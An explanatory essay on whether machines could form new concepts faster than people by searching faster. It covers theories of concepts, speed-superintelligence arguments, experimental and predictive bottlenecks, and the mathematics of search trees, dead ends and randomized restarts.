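# Can machines learn new concepts faster than people by searching faster?

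## Concepts, search and the ways a learner can be fast

Concept learning is the acquisition of new ways to group or describe things. Examples include a child learning to tell dogs from cats and a mathematician devising a definition that settles an old problem. Artificial neural networks also do some of it when they learn to sort photographs into categories that nobody listed in advance. Some philosophers and AI researchers treat thinking as search, and they expect machines to form concepts faster than any person could because computers take their steps far faster than brains do. Sceptics also treat thinking as search, but they reply that the number of possibilities grows faster than any computer's speed, and that a quick thinker still has to wait for data.

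### Problem solving as search

A solver chooses one of several options, then faces a new set. These choices form a tree, with the starting point at the root and a finished attempt at the tip of every branch. The *search space* is the set of all candidates the solver could try, such as moves in a game, proofs, programs or scientific hypotheses. The *branching factor* is the number of options at each step. A proof of ten steps with a hundred choices at each has 100<sup>10</sup> possible paths, far too many to search by brute force, according to the mathematician Asvin G. in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (2026).

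Chess players use what they already know to search only a small part of the tree of possible moves. A strong player recognises typical pawn structures and dangerous arrangements of pieces, and calculates only the few moves that these suggest. Trying promising options first and skipping most of the rest is called *selective search*. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, works in a similar way. A neural network gives each legal move a probability, and a tree search uses those probabilities to guide which hypothetical continuations it explores. The network stays fixed during a game, but between games it is trained on the results of the search, so that the next search starts from better guesses.

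Asvin G. cares most about how the outcome of a search feeds back into the solver's knowledge. He notes that a calculation on fixed data cannot add information in Claude Shannon's sense, because the data already determine the result. Yet mathematicians call some calculations informative, and they seem right to. He explains that the uncertainty lies in a conjecture, not in the data. A mathematician learns a great deal from a special case that raises her confidence in her conjecture from 50% to 95%, but she may learn nothing from another calculation just as long. How much she learns depends heavily on the terms in which she has posed the problem.

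### Concepts as changes to a search

Asvin G. defines a concept as "anything that reshapes a search landscape", where the landscape is the tree of all paths that some fixed language of moves allows. An *implicit concept* changes which moves the solver tries first but leaves the moves themselves unchanged. Examples are AlphaGo's learned preferences and a chess player's feeling that a position looks dangerous. An *explicit concept* adds something to the language, usually with a name, so the solver can take a step it could not state before.

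His first example is an old puzzle. Two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a board of 64 squares, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. Every attempt fails, but a solver who thinks only in placements learns almost nothing from a failure, since some other arrangement might still work. Suppose the solver colours the squares alternately, as on a chessboard. Each domino has to cover one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But the two missing corners had the same colour, which leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. This count proves that no tiling exists, without any search through placements. A solver can learn from experience to look for a quantity that stays the same whatever one does, but still has to find the colouring in this particular problem.

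The other example is the Königsberg bridge problem. The city had seven bridges joining four landmasses, and people wondered whether a single walk could cross every bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler counted the bridges at each landmass instead of trying routes. A walker who passes through a landmass arrives by one bridge and leaves by another, so the bridges there are used in pairs. Only the landmasses where the walk begins and ends can have an odd number of bridges, so at most two landmasses can. In Königsberg, one landmass had five bridges and the others had three each. All four numbers are odd, so no such walk exists. Mathematicians now call the number of connections at a point its degree, and they can apply Euler's test to any network in seconds.

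Asvin G. concludes that no improvement in people's intuition about routes could have settled the question. For Königsberg alone, this is too strong. Its seven bridges can be ordered in only 5,040 ways, and a clerk could have checked them all. The chessboard also has a finite list of arrangements, though a far longer one. But the clerk's list would not answer the question for the next town, which may have seventy bridges. Fast search can therefore replace a concept when the problem is small, but it soon fails as the problem grows.

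Another advantage of named concepts is that people can pass them on and combine them. Dmitri Mendeleev combined two concepts chemists already had, atomic weight and families of elements with similar behaviour. His table had gaps, and from one of them he predicted the properties of gallium before chemists discovered it in 1875. With use, applying an explicit concept also becomes a habit. A student of graph theory today applies the idea of degree without thinking about it, much as a chess player sees a fork.

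### Concepts as regions, and as rules

The philosopher Paul Churchland, in *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), starts from neurons instead of moves. At any instant, each of the *n* neurons in a layer of a neural network has some level of activation, and those *n* numbers fix a point in *n*-dimensional space. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons, which changes where each input lands in that space. Churchland's favourite case is a face-recognition network by Cottrell and Metcalfe, with eighty neurons in its middle layer and roughly a hundred training images. Before training, the images landed at random in the eighty-dimensional space. Afterwards, pictures without faces sat in a small pocket near the origin, male and female faces had separate regions, and different pictures of the same person clustered around a typical point.

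Churchland holds that those regions are the network's concepts and that "every concept is a volume", a large one for *face* and a small one for *Mary*. These concepts also carry knowledge. When the experimenters covered a fifth of Mary's face, across the eyes, the network still identified her, and its middle layer held a compressed version of the covered eyes. None of this requires language, and Churchland thinks animals have conceptual frameworks that rival ours.

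Margaret Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) describes styles of thought as conceptual spaces. A conceptual space is everything that a set of rules allows, such as the molecules a chemical theory permits or the melodies a musical style permits. A thinker can explore the space by finding what the rules already allow, or transform it by changing or dropping a rule, which makes possible ideas that nobody could have generated before. In her standard example of transformation, chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out rings, until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring. A new field of chemistry followed. A third type of creativity, combination, joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are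 new in history. Conceptual learning includes both, but only the second kind extends what people already know.

Boden admits that exploration and transformation have no sharp boundary, because any rule change, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before. Her *Precis of The creative mind* (1994) treats the difference as a matter of degree, comparing small changes to opening a door to an unvisited room and large ones to building a different house. In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, Geraint Wiggins (2006) attributes part of the problem to her not separating the rules that define what belongs to the space from the technique a particular creator uses to move through it. An expert organist and a struggling student may share the same rules of Bach-style harmony but differ entirely in technique, and a given technique may never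 reach some of the ideas the rules permit. Changing the technique then makes new ideas reachable without changing the space, which is close to what Asvin G. means by an implicit concept.

The accounts disagree about a Go program that has just finished training. Training has changed the program's preferences among the legal moves, but not which moves are legal. According to Asvin G., the program has gained implicit concepts but no explicit ones. Churchland's theory does not make this distinction. If training has created new regions in the network's activation space, the program has new concepts, whether or not they have names. By Boden's test there is no transformation, because the rules of Go define the space and nobody changed them. That conclusion depends on how the space is defined. In *Creativity of Deep Learning*, Basalla, Schneider and vom Brocke (2020) identified the space with what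 a network has learned, and on that definition they judged that a 2017 game program, which paired a neural network with tree search, had achieved transformation.

Churchland and Asvin G. differ again over great discoveries. Isaac Newton saw that the force that brings down apples might also hold the moon in its orbit. As a critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, Churchland's later book *Plato's Camera* (2012) treats this as the redeployment of an existing framework in a new domain, which differs from the slow growth of new regions. By Asvin G.'s test, Newton's step looks as new as Euler's, because it let astronomers pose calculations they could not pose before. Churchland's theory also makes it hard to establish that a machine has a concept no person has. This would require comparing the machine's activation space with a human one, and Churchland's method is to lay one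 map over the other and look for a match. Isaac (2014), in *Review of Paul M. Churchland, Plato's Camera*, objects that this method does not obviously extend to spaces with different numbers of dimensions, and two brains seldom use exactly the same number of neurons for anything.

Wiggins argues that transformation is exploration at a higher level, where the creator searches among possible sets of rules instead of among the ideas that one set allows. If so, a machine that searches faster should be able to invent concepts faster too. Boden replies that transformation alters some of the initial rules while exploration alters none. That distinguishes two kinds of result, but it does not rule out that search produces both, and her own example of how a program can vary a style is the genetic algorithm, which searches by mutation and selection. Wiggins himself gives a better reason for caution.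 A creator can search among rules only if it has some representation of the rules it is following and a way to tell which changes are worth keeping. He saw no clear way for a program to choose a target automatically when its technique never reaches the valuable ideas in its space, except through chance, outside help or a systematic search of the space.

### Four ways to be fast and three yardsticks

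A learner can be faster by taking each step more quickly, running many copies of itself at once, choosing better what to try, or learning more from each trial. Before the germ theory of disease, doctors could learn little from a failed treatment. As Asvin G. observes, a patient's failure to recover didn't show them what had gone wrong. Once doctors had the concept of an infecting agent, they could ask whether the bacterium was present and whether the drug killed it in culture, and so learn far more from the same failure.

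Simple arithmetic distinguishes these ways of being fast. Suppose a learner needs *N* trials of *t* hours each, and copies of it run *k* trials at once and pool the results. Learning then takes *Nt/k* hours. Quicker steps reduce *t* and more copies raise *k*, but *N* falls only when the learner picks better trials or learns more from each.

A learner can therefore take less time than another while needing far more examples. Asvin G. estimates that a strong chess player learns concepts from hundreds or thousands of games, and AlphaGo from millions. In an example with invented but plausible figures, a person needs 1,000 one-hour games, which take 1,000 hours. A program needs a million games, but it finishes each in 36 seconds and plays a hundred at a time, so it takes 100 hours. The program learns in a tenth of the time but needs a thousand times as many games. If each of its games took an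 hour and it could play only one at a time, it would need about 114 years.

Learning speed can also be measured by the number of examples a learner needs, rather than by time. *Sample efficiency* is how much a learner gains from each example or trial, and some animals do very well by this measure. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews faults Churchland, whose networks learn slowly, for overlooking them. After watching another bee's dance once, a bee knows the direction and distance of a source of nectar. A baboon that overhears a single quarrel can learn that two families have changed rank. In both cases the animal learns a fact that fits a scheme it already has, which is less than learning a new concept. The scheme itself may owe little to the animal's own experience. The same review cites monkeys that could tell faces apart almost normally even though they had never seen one, because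 their human keepers wore masks. The number of examples a learner needs therefore depends on where the counting starts. A person playing a first game of chess has already had years of practice at seeing, planning and following rules.

The remaining measure is computation, the total number of operations that the learning or the solution takes. A hundred copies working for an hour do as much computing as one copy working for a hundred hours, so running in parallel gains nothing by this measure. Choosing well also takes computation, since AlphaGo has to run its network to decide which moves to examine.

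People are poor at long calculations and can hold only a few things in mind. Asvin G. thinks this is why human mathematics relies so heavily on concepts, which shorten a search enough for a person to finish it. A machine can search more and rely less on concepts. According to the four colour theorem, any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, their ideas reduced infinitely many possible maps to 1,482 configurations, which a computer took more than a thousand hours to check. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler proof with 633 configurations.

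## The argument from speed and its bottlenecks

In the proof of the four colour theorem, people supplied the ideas and a computer checked the cases. Churchland expected machines to supply ideas as well, and much faster than people. In a 1996 interview with *Wired*, he pointed out that signals travel about a million times faster in wire than in nerves, so an electronic brain could learn a million times faster than a person if information reached it fast enough. In *Speaking Minds* (1995), a book of interviews with cognitive scientists, he thought that in perhaps fifteen or twenty years AI might be good enough to help think up new scientific theories, and that electronic neural networks would do this ten million times faster than people.

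The argument has four premises:

1. A machine can carry out the steps of human thinking many times faster than a brain can.
2. A learner that thinks faster also forms new concepts faster, in roughly the same proportion.
3. The information that learning requires can reach the machine as fast as the machine can use it.
4. Human thinkers are still far from the limits of what thought can find out.

If all four hold, a machine could form concepts thousands or even millions of times faster than people do. The claim is about elapsed time, not the number of examples or the amount of computation needed.

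### From fast signals to fast thought

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), uses the term *speed superintelligence* for a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had already given an example in *Self-improving AI* (2007). He imagined a program with human-level intelligence that never improves its own design. He predicted that ten years later it would run 1,000 times as fast on a computer of the same price. It could then take a college course in ten minutes, including homework, write a well-researched book in two or three hours, and do a person's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

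Most of these figures fit a factor of 1,000. Ten minutes become 167 hours of human time, about right for a course, and two weeks become 38 years. Hall also says that the program would read an average book in one second, which is too fast for this factor because it implies that a person reads the book in 17 minutes. The factor of 1,000 is also generous, because it requires the computing power that a dollar buys to double every year for ten years. If it doubles every two years instead, the program ends up only 32 times as fast.

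Fast signals do not guarantee fast thought, because a brain has billions of neurons working at once. A chip a million times faster than a neuron loses its whole advantage if it has to do the work of a million neurons one after another. Churchland recognized this problem in *Speaking Minds*, where he said that a Turing machine, the simple step-by-step computer of mathematical theory, might in principle do whatever a mouse does but need 10<sup>89</sup> years to do it. He wanted engineers to build neural networks directly into chips instead of simulating them on ordinary computers.

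Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, assumes a much smaller gain than Churchland. Neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond, and he considers a thousandfold speed-up from switching to silicon and copper a conservative estimate. At that speed, he suggests, a machine could go from school physics to relativity in a day. The arithmetic is reasonable, since a thousand days of work without sleep contain as many hours as twelve ordinary working years. But Einstein could work at a desk because other people had already spent decades measuring light and electricity.

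Some forecasts treat the speed of minds and the number of minds as interchangeable. Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, predicted that a personal computer of 2040 would be able to simulate 10,000 brains, each running 10,000 times faster than a human one, or a single mind running 100 million times faster. The two options use the same amount of computing, but they do the same work only if the 10,000 brains can divide the problem among themselves. Kurzweil adds that speed alone will not produce human-level intelligence. The machine also needs the right organisation, and it has to learn, which takes people a couple of decades.

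### From fast thought to new concepts

A fast learner may still be unable to learn some things. Hall observes that chimpanzees will never create a chimpanzee-level AI, no matter how long they work. He wonders whether a speeded-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself. He finds no such limit on what the scientific community as a whole can learn, partly because some scientists escape the assumptions that trap others. If he is right, a machine that imitated a whole community of researchers would have no fixed limit either.

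In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala (2016) looks more closely at what a fast learner would have to acquire. Drawing on studies of human experts, Sotala argues that expertise consists of mental representations, which let an expert see what matters in a situation, what is likely to happen next and what to do about it. A novice firefighter has to reason through the options and often chooses badly, while an experienced one recognises a typical garage fire and usually knows at once how to respond. When the situation is unfamiliar, the expert imagines how possible actions would turn out, such as whether a rescue harness would put dangerous force on the wearer. These representations are implicit concepts in Asvin G.'s sense.

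Machine-learning systems also discover which features of their data matter, so Sotala expects future AI to acquire representations of this kind, and perhaps better ones. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, people's mental simulations seldom handle more than about three causes and six steps. A machine could keep track of more causes and follow several lines of inquiry at once. It could also analyse everything it encountered as closely as a chess student analyses a grandmaster's game, which might let it learn faster and learn more from each example. Sotala admits that extra memory chips would not be enough. People's working memory may differ because some people are better at telling relevant information from irrelevant, and a machine would need better software to do that.

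Many of the limits on human learning need not apply to machines. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, lists three. People have limited time, because a lifetime holds less than a million hours of experience; limited computation, because each person has one brain of fixed capacity; and limited communication, because nobody can copy what they know directly into another brain. People work around the last limit with language, teaching and writing. Machines can copy what they learn directly to one another, so the others can benefit from a lesson even if learning it destroyed the first machine. Loosemore considers copying one of the main sources of rapid growth, because an AI that had become a world expert could immediately be copied to create a community of experts.

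Faster thinking may not always produce more concepts, because a machine that can search more relies on concepts less, as Asvin G. noted. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, working through intermediate goals such as completing one side first, and their methods fit into a short booklet. Computers have found solutions of no more than 20 moves from any starting position, but according to Griffiths these are stored in a gigantic lookup table with little underlying structure. A student could learn much more from the booklet than from the table.

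In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers made the link between ability and results explicit for the design of intelligent machines. He argues that human-level AI would lead to AI that surpasses people, and then to AI that surpasses them by far. The argument depends on a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its makers can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the process can continue. Critics such as David Thorstad doubt that the gains would continue at this rate, because later improvements may be harder to find. Proportionality also fails for any work that includes waiting that intelligence cannot shorten.

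### Waiting for information

Churchland said his millionfold gain depended on the supply of information. An ordinary disk can supply existing text fast enough. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a listener a million times faster would take in 2.5 million words, or roughly 15 megabytes, a second. Griffiths reports that the language model GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which a person speaking without pause would need more than 5,000 years to say. The faster listener would get through them in under two days and would then have to wait for people to write more.

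A learner also has to find out whether its guesses were right. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who compared professions where experts perform well with those where they perform badly. Weather forecasters do well because they face the same task every day and soon learn whether it rained. Intelligence analysts do badly because each case is different and they may never learn whether their judgement was correct. Thinking a thousand times faster would not give an analyst any more feedback.

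Sotala replies that a lot of feedback is already on record. Chess players improve by covering up a grandmaster's next move, guessing it and then looking. An AI could do the same with recorded conversations, forum posts and scientific papers, checking its predictions against what people did. This would work well for many skills but less well for new science, because existing records cover only what people have already observed. There are no records, for example, of how patients respond to a drug that nobody has taken. Sotala accepts that physics would probably need new experiments, and suggests that an AI could begin with fields that require little contact with the outside world, such as mathematics and software security.

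The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, objects to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no one could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the papers do not contain the necessary data. Biologists have to run experiments, and a cell's slow metabolism limits how fast they can do so. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up discovery considerably, but rejects the idea that discoveries will follow as soon as the AI exists. Bostrom partly agrees. He expects a very fast mind to prefer working with digital objects, because the physical world would seem to it to move in slow motion.

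A formula from computer engineering shows how much the waiting matters. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer brings less and less benefit, because some parts of a program have to run one after another. The same reasoning applies to research. Let *p* be the share of a discovery cycle that goes on thinking, and suppose that a machine thinks *s* times faster than a person while the rest of the cycle takes as long as before. The cycle then takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its original time, and the overall gain in speed is

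1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a cycle takes ten days, nine for thinking and one for an experiment. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the nine days shrink to 13 minutes, but the experiment still takes a day, so the whole cycle is 9.9 times faster. If thinking took no time, the cycle would be ten times faster. The table gives the speedup for cycles in which thinking takes a different share of the time.

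| Share of the cycle spent thinking | Gain if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Gain if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 1,000 |

A machine that thinks a thousand times faster therefore achieves close to a thousandfold gain only where experiments take up a tiny share of the work. Mathematics may be such a field, but drug testing is not, since a trial may follow patients for five years. The formula does not give the share taken up by experiments in any particular field, so it has to come from records of how researchers spend their time.

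Amdahl's formula treats the experiments as fixed, but defenders of the argument from speed reply that a clever machine would change them. Loosemore suggests that instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, an AI might think of a tiny experiment that yields the same information much sooner. In the ten-day cycle, with thought sped up a thousandfold, cutting the experiment from a day to 2.4 hours would raise the overall gain from 9.9 to about 92. Choosing better experiments also reduces the number of cycles. If five well-chosen experiments can yield as much information as ten, the gain doubles.

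Running experiments in parallel helps when they do not depend on one another. A laboratory with enough equipment can test a hundred compounds in the time it takes to test one. But if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, ten week-long experiments take ten weeks, however many laboratories are free. Loosemore himself recognises this problem.

Simulation can replace some experiments. Kelly objects that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and that someone still has to test it against reality. Both points are true, but omissions are not always harmful. Astronomers can calculate in a moment when an eclipse will occur centuries from now, because they can ignore almost everything about the sun and the moon except how they move. A good concept often works the same way, by picking out the few things that matter. But astronomers could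 trust this simplification only after long observation of the sky, and nobody yet knows what can safely be left out of a simulated human body.

Loosemore also has a more general reason for optimism. He says companies complain that researchers are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. If a shortage of scientists is what limits research today, it would be a strange coincidence if experiments had also reached their greatest possible speed. Experiments can therefore probably become faster, but this argument does not show by how much. In the ten-day example, a thousandfold gain would require finishing the day-long experiment in less than 15 minutes, even if thinking took no time. Today's complaints also come from laboratories where thinking is slow, and they would be different if machines did the thinking a thousand times faster. Loosemore himself says that a thousand years of science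 might arrive in one year only if the speed of experiments does not become a significant factor.

Learning can require both thought and waiting, as an example that Sotala takes from Klein shows. When Poland began changing from socialism to a market economy, a professor predicted the results with a simple mental model of inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. He expected unemployment to start rising after about six months, from under 1% to perhaps 10%. It rose more slowly, probably because the government was less willing to close unproductive plants than it had claimed. Sotala points out that the professor could improve his next model by adding the government's caution. A faster thinker might have considered this factor from the start, but it could not have confirmed its importance until the government had acted and the unemployment figures had come in.

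Hall and Sotala disagree about how quickly a machine could overtake people. Hall expected a slow start, because the first human-level AI would need one of the world's largest supercomputers just to match a person's speed, and because turning a theory of mind into working software would take years. He also expected the first such systems to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but language models now write a great deal of software. Sotala found no practical minimum for the time an AI would need to surpass people, and concluded that scenarios lasting only days or weeks remained plausible. But failing to find a minimum is weak evidence that the time would be short, because it leaves open how long the necessary experiments would take.

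### The limits of prediction

More thinking may also stop helping when the data are already at hand. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence made this objection in a 2016 essay that Sotala quotes at length. Small errors in the starting data grow as a forecaster looks further ahead, and beyond some point they swamp the forecast, so extra computing power makes no difference. Lawrence concludes that there is probably a limit on how intelligent anything can be, since good decisions depend on knowing their consequences.

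A faster computer cannot make up for inaccurate measurements. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day. Measurements twice as accurate then extend the useful forecast by one day. Extending it by ten days requires measurements about 1,000 times as accurate, and extending it by twenty days requires about a million times. Real weather is more complicated, but forecasters do face this problem because they have far fewer observations than the atmosphere has ways to vary.

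Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason why human ability should be close to them. The birth canal limits the size of the brain, which also uses a lot of energy and sends signals slowly. These constraints are unrelated to how much more there is to know. Kelly asks what evidence we have that humans are not the limit of intelligence. The biology is not direct evidence, but it would be surprising if a limit set by childbirth and diet fell exactly where further intelligence stopped being useful.

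Some people predict much better than others from the same public information. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, the best participants, known as superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. Sotala argues that they did not do this by examining vastly more possibilities, since at least some spent only a few hours a day on many questions. They were better at breaking a question into parts. One, for example, had to judge whether scientists would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. He first asked whether polonium could still be detectable after so many years, then listed the ways it might have got there, including someone planting it after Arafat's death.

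These results show that better thinking can extend a forecast without better measurements, at least over periods of up to a year. Over longer periods the advantage may vanish. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at forecasting political events many years ahead. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task itself was impossible. Sotala replies that what can be predicted depends on knowledge and equipment, and that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. This is a fair reply to the claim that long-range political forecasting will always be impossible, but meteorology also needed weather stations and many years of records, so it is a poor example of what faster thought can do alone.

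A fast learner may not need to see far ahead. Sotala compares it to a good chess player, who cannot plan the whole game from the first move but responds better than a novice to each new position. When new information keeps arriving, a machine that learned faster from each event could correct its ideas while people were still discussing what had happened. Lawrence's objection hardly applies to mathematical concepts. Euler did not have to predict anything about the citizens of Königsberg, and measurement errors do not grow from one line of a proof to the next. A mathematician looking for a new idea has all the data she needs, and the difficulty is the number of possibilities she would have to search.

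## The cost of search and of dead ends

Asvin G.'s ten-step proof, with 100 options at each step, has 10<sup>20</sup> possible paths. A computer that checks a billion paths a second would need about 3,200 years to go through them all. A computer a million times faster would finish in 28 hours. But three more steps would multiply the number of paths by a million, and the faster computer would then need about 3,200 years too.

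### How search trees grow

With *b* options at each of *d* steps, a search tree has *b*<sup>*d*</sup> paths. A computer *s* times faster can search log *s* / log *b* steps further in the same time. The table gives the number of extra steps for several values of *b*, including rough averages for chess and Go.

| Options at each step | Extra steps from a 1,000-fold speed-up | Extra steps from a million-fold speed-up |
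|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 35 (chess) | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 250 (Go) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Better selection helps far more than a faster computer. If the solver can narrow the 100 options to ten at each step, the ten-step proof has only 10<sup>10</sup> paths, and the original slow computer can check them in ten seconds. That reduces the number of paths by a factor of ten billion, and for a twenty-step proof by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup>.

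A solver that considers only a shortlist of options may discard the right one. If a shortlist of ten includes the right option 90% of the time, every correct step survives in only 35% of searches for a ten-step proof and 4% for a thirty-step proof. Longer problems therefore need more reliable selection. In two-player games, alpha–beta pruning avoids this risk by skipping only moves that cannot change the result. If there are *b* options per move and the search looks *d* moves ahead, examining the best moves first reduces the number of positions from *b*<sup>*d*</sup> to about *b*<sup>*d*/2</sup>. This is equivalent to cutting 100 options per move to ten.

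The size of a search tree is a poor guide to difficulty when a solver can reject a path before reaching its end. In *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*, Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998) scheduled sports tournaments in which every team plays every other once and no team plays more than twice in the same time slot. With 14 teams, there are 91 matches and about 10<sup>140</sup> ways to order them. Their program found a valid schedule in under seven minutes. When it detected that a partial schedule broke the rules, it could discard all schedules that began the same way without building them. But with 16 teams, it found no valid schedule in 24 hours.

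The same contrast appears in satisfiability problems, where the task is to find whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets a list of conditions. A hundred variables allow about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. In the lecture slides *Advanced Satisfiability*, Mausam gives this number as the worst case but calls the best solvers "superfast". A reader commenting on the blogger Alexander Kruel's essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* applied this to machines that improve themselves. The reader noted that designing circuits and managing memory both involve problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, but accepted that the cases engineers meet may be regular enough to be much easier.

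### Searching through programs

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a method, now called universal search, that requires only a *verifier*, a procedure that checks whether a candidate solution is correct, and no knowledge of the subject. The method runs all possible programs in turn and gives a program of *l* bits a share of the computing time proportional to 2<sup>−*l*</sup>, so each extra bit halves a program's share. If a program of *l* bits would solve the problem in *t* steps on its own, universal search solves it in roughly 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t* steps.

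The factor 2<sup>*l*</sup> doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so in theory universal search is slower than the best program by only a fixed multiple, but in practice that multiple is enormous. Finding a 100-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps would take about 10<sup>33</sup> steps, or 40 million years at a billion billion steps a second. Each added bit doubles the search time, so a million-fold speed-up extends the search to programs about 20 bits longer, which is less than three characters of ordinary text.

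A concept can shorten the program instead. Suppose the solution uses a 60-bit routine three times, which takes 180 bits. If the language has a 10-bit name for that routine, the three uses take 30 bits, and the search becomes 2<sup>150</sup> times faster. Somebody has to find the routine first. Universal search could find it separately, with a slowdown factor of 2<sup>60</sup>, but only if the routine solves some simpler problem, since otherwise the verifier would not accept it. There are also only 1,024 ten-bit names, so a language that makes some programs shorter has to make others longer.

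### The price of a dead end

A *dead end* is a line of search that yields no solution. Suppose that one line in 1,000 succeeds, that each line takes ten hours to follow, and that the solver picks lines at random. On average, it will follow 1,000 lines, including the successful one, and take 10,000 hours. If it can recognise a failure after one hour, it will spend an average of 999 hours on failures and ten on the success, or 1,009 hours in all.

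More generally, if a fraction *p* of lines succeed, a failure costs *f* hours and a success costs *c* hours, the expected cost is

(1/*p* − 1)*f* + *c*.

Choosing better lines raises *p*, and recognising failures sooner lowers *f*. The two improvements work well together.

| Change | Expected hours |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| One line in 100 succeeds | 1,000 |
| The solver recognises failures after one hour | 1,009 |
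| Both | 109 |

A solver that simply worked ten times faster would also need 1,000 hours, so in this example recognizing dead ends early saves about as much time as a tenfold increase in speed.

Early tests are sometimes wrong, but even a fairly inaccurate one is useful. If the one-hour test wrongly rejects half of the lines that would have succeeded, the expected time rises to about 2,009 hours. If it never rejects a good line but misses one failure in ten, the expected time is about 1,908 hours. Both are about a fifth of the expected time without a test.

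The calculation also assumes that the solver learns nothing from its failures. If exactly one line in a list of 1,000 worked, a solver that merely avoided repeating itself would need about 500 attempts on average. One that understood why a line had failed could often rule out many others at once, as the colouring does for the chessboard and its dominoes.

### Heavy tails and restarts

The average length of a search can hide enormous variation between runs. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, ran a program 10,000 times on a single puzzle. The program had to complete an 11-by-11 grid, with 30% of its squares already filled, so that every symbol appeared once in each row and column. When it got stuck, it backtracked, undoing its latest choices and trying others. The runs differed only in the program's random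 choices between options that looked equally good. Half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs found a solution within 1,000 backtracks, while 5% had found none after a million.

A bad choice near the start can cause such a long run, because the program then has to search a huge part of the tree that contains no solution. Suppose that each extra level of depth makes a barren region half as likely but three times as expensive to search. The rare deep regions then account for most of the total time. The chance that a run takes more than *x* steps falls roughly as a power of *x*:

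P(*X* > *x*) ≈ *Cx*<sup>−α</sup>,

where *C* is a constant and α in this example is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. Statisticians call such a distribution *heavy-tailed*. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. For a 12-team tournament, Gomes and colleagues estimated in 1998 that α was 0.7. Runs ten times as long are then only five times as rare, so they add twice as much to the total time. A real search has to end eventually, but the limit is so remote that in the grid experiment the average kept jumping about as more runs came in.

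The remedy is to give up early and start again with different random choices. For a problem of moving packages by truck and aeroplane, the original program took 108 minutes, and a version with random choices and restarts took 95 seconds on average. A program with restarts also solved the 16-team tournament in an average of 1.4 hours. The next table gives results for the package problem with different cutoffs, the maximum number of backtracks before a restart.

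| Cutoff | Runs that succeeded | Average total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 16,000 | 14% | 107,611 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

The best cutoff in the table was 16, even though more than 99% of those runs failed. With a cutoff of 128,000, nearly a third of runs succeeded, but the total search effort was 165 times higher. A machine can therefore do well even when most of its runs fail, provided that each failed run takes little effort.

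Running several copies at once has a similar effect. If two copies make different random choices and both stop when either finishes, the exponent α doubles. For the 12-team tournament, it would rise from 0.7 to 1.4, which makes the average running time finite. Two copies can therefore be more than twice as fast as one, though a single machine that restarts gets much of the same benefit.

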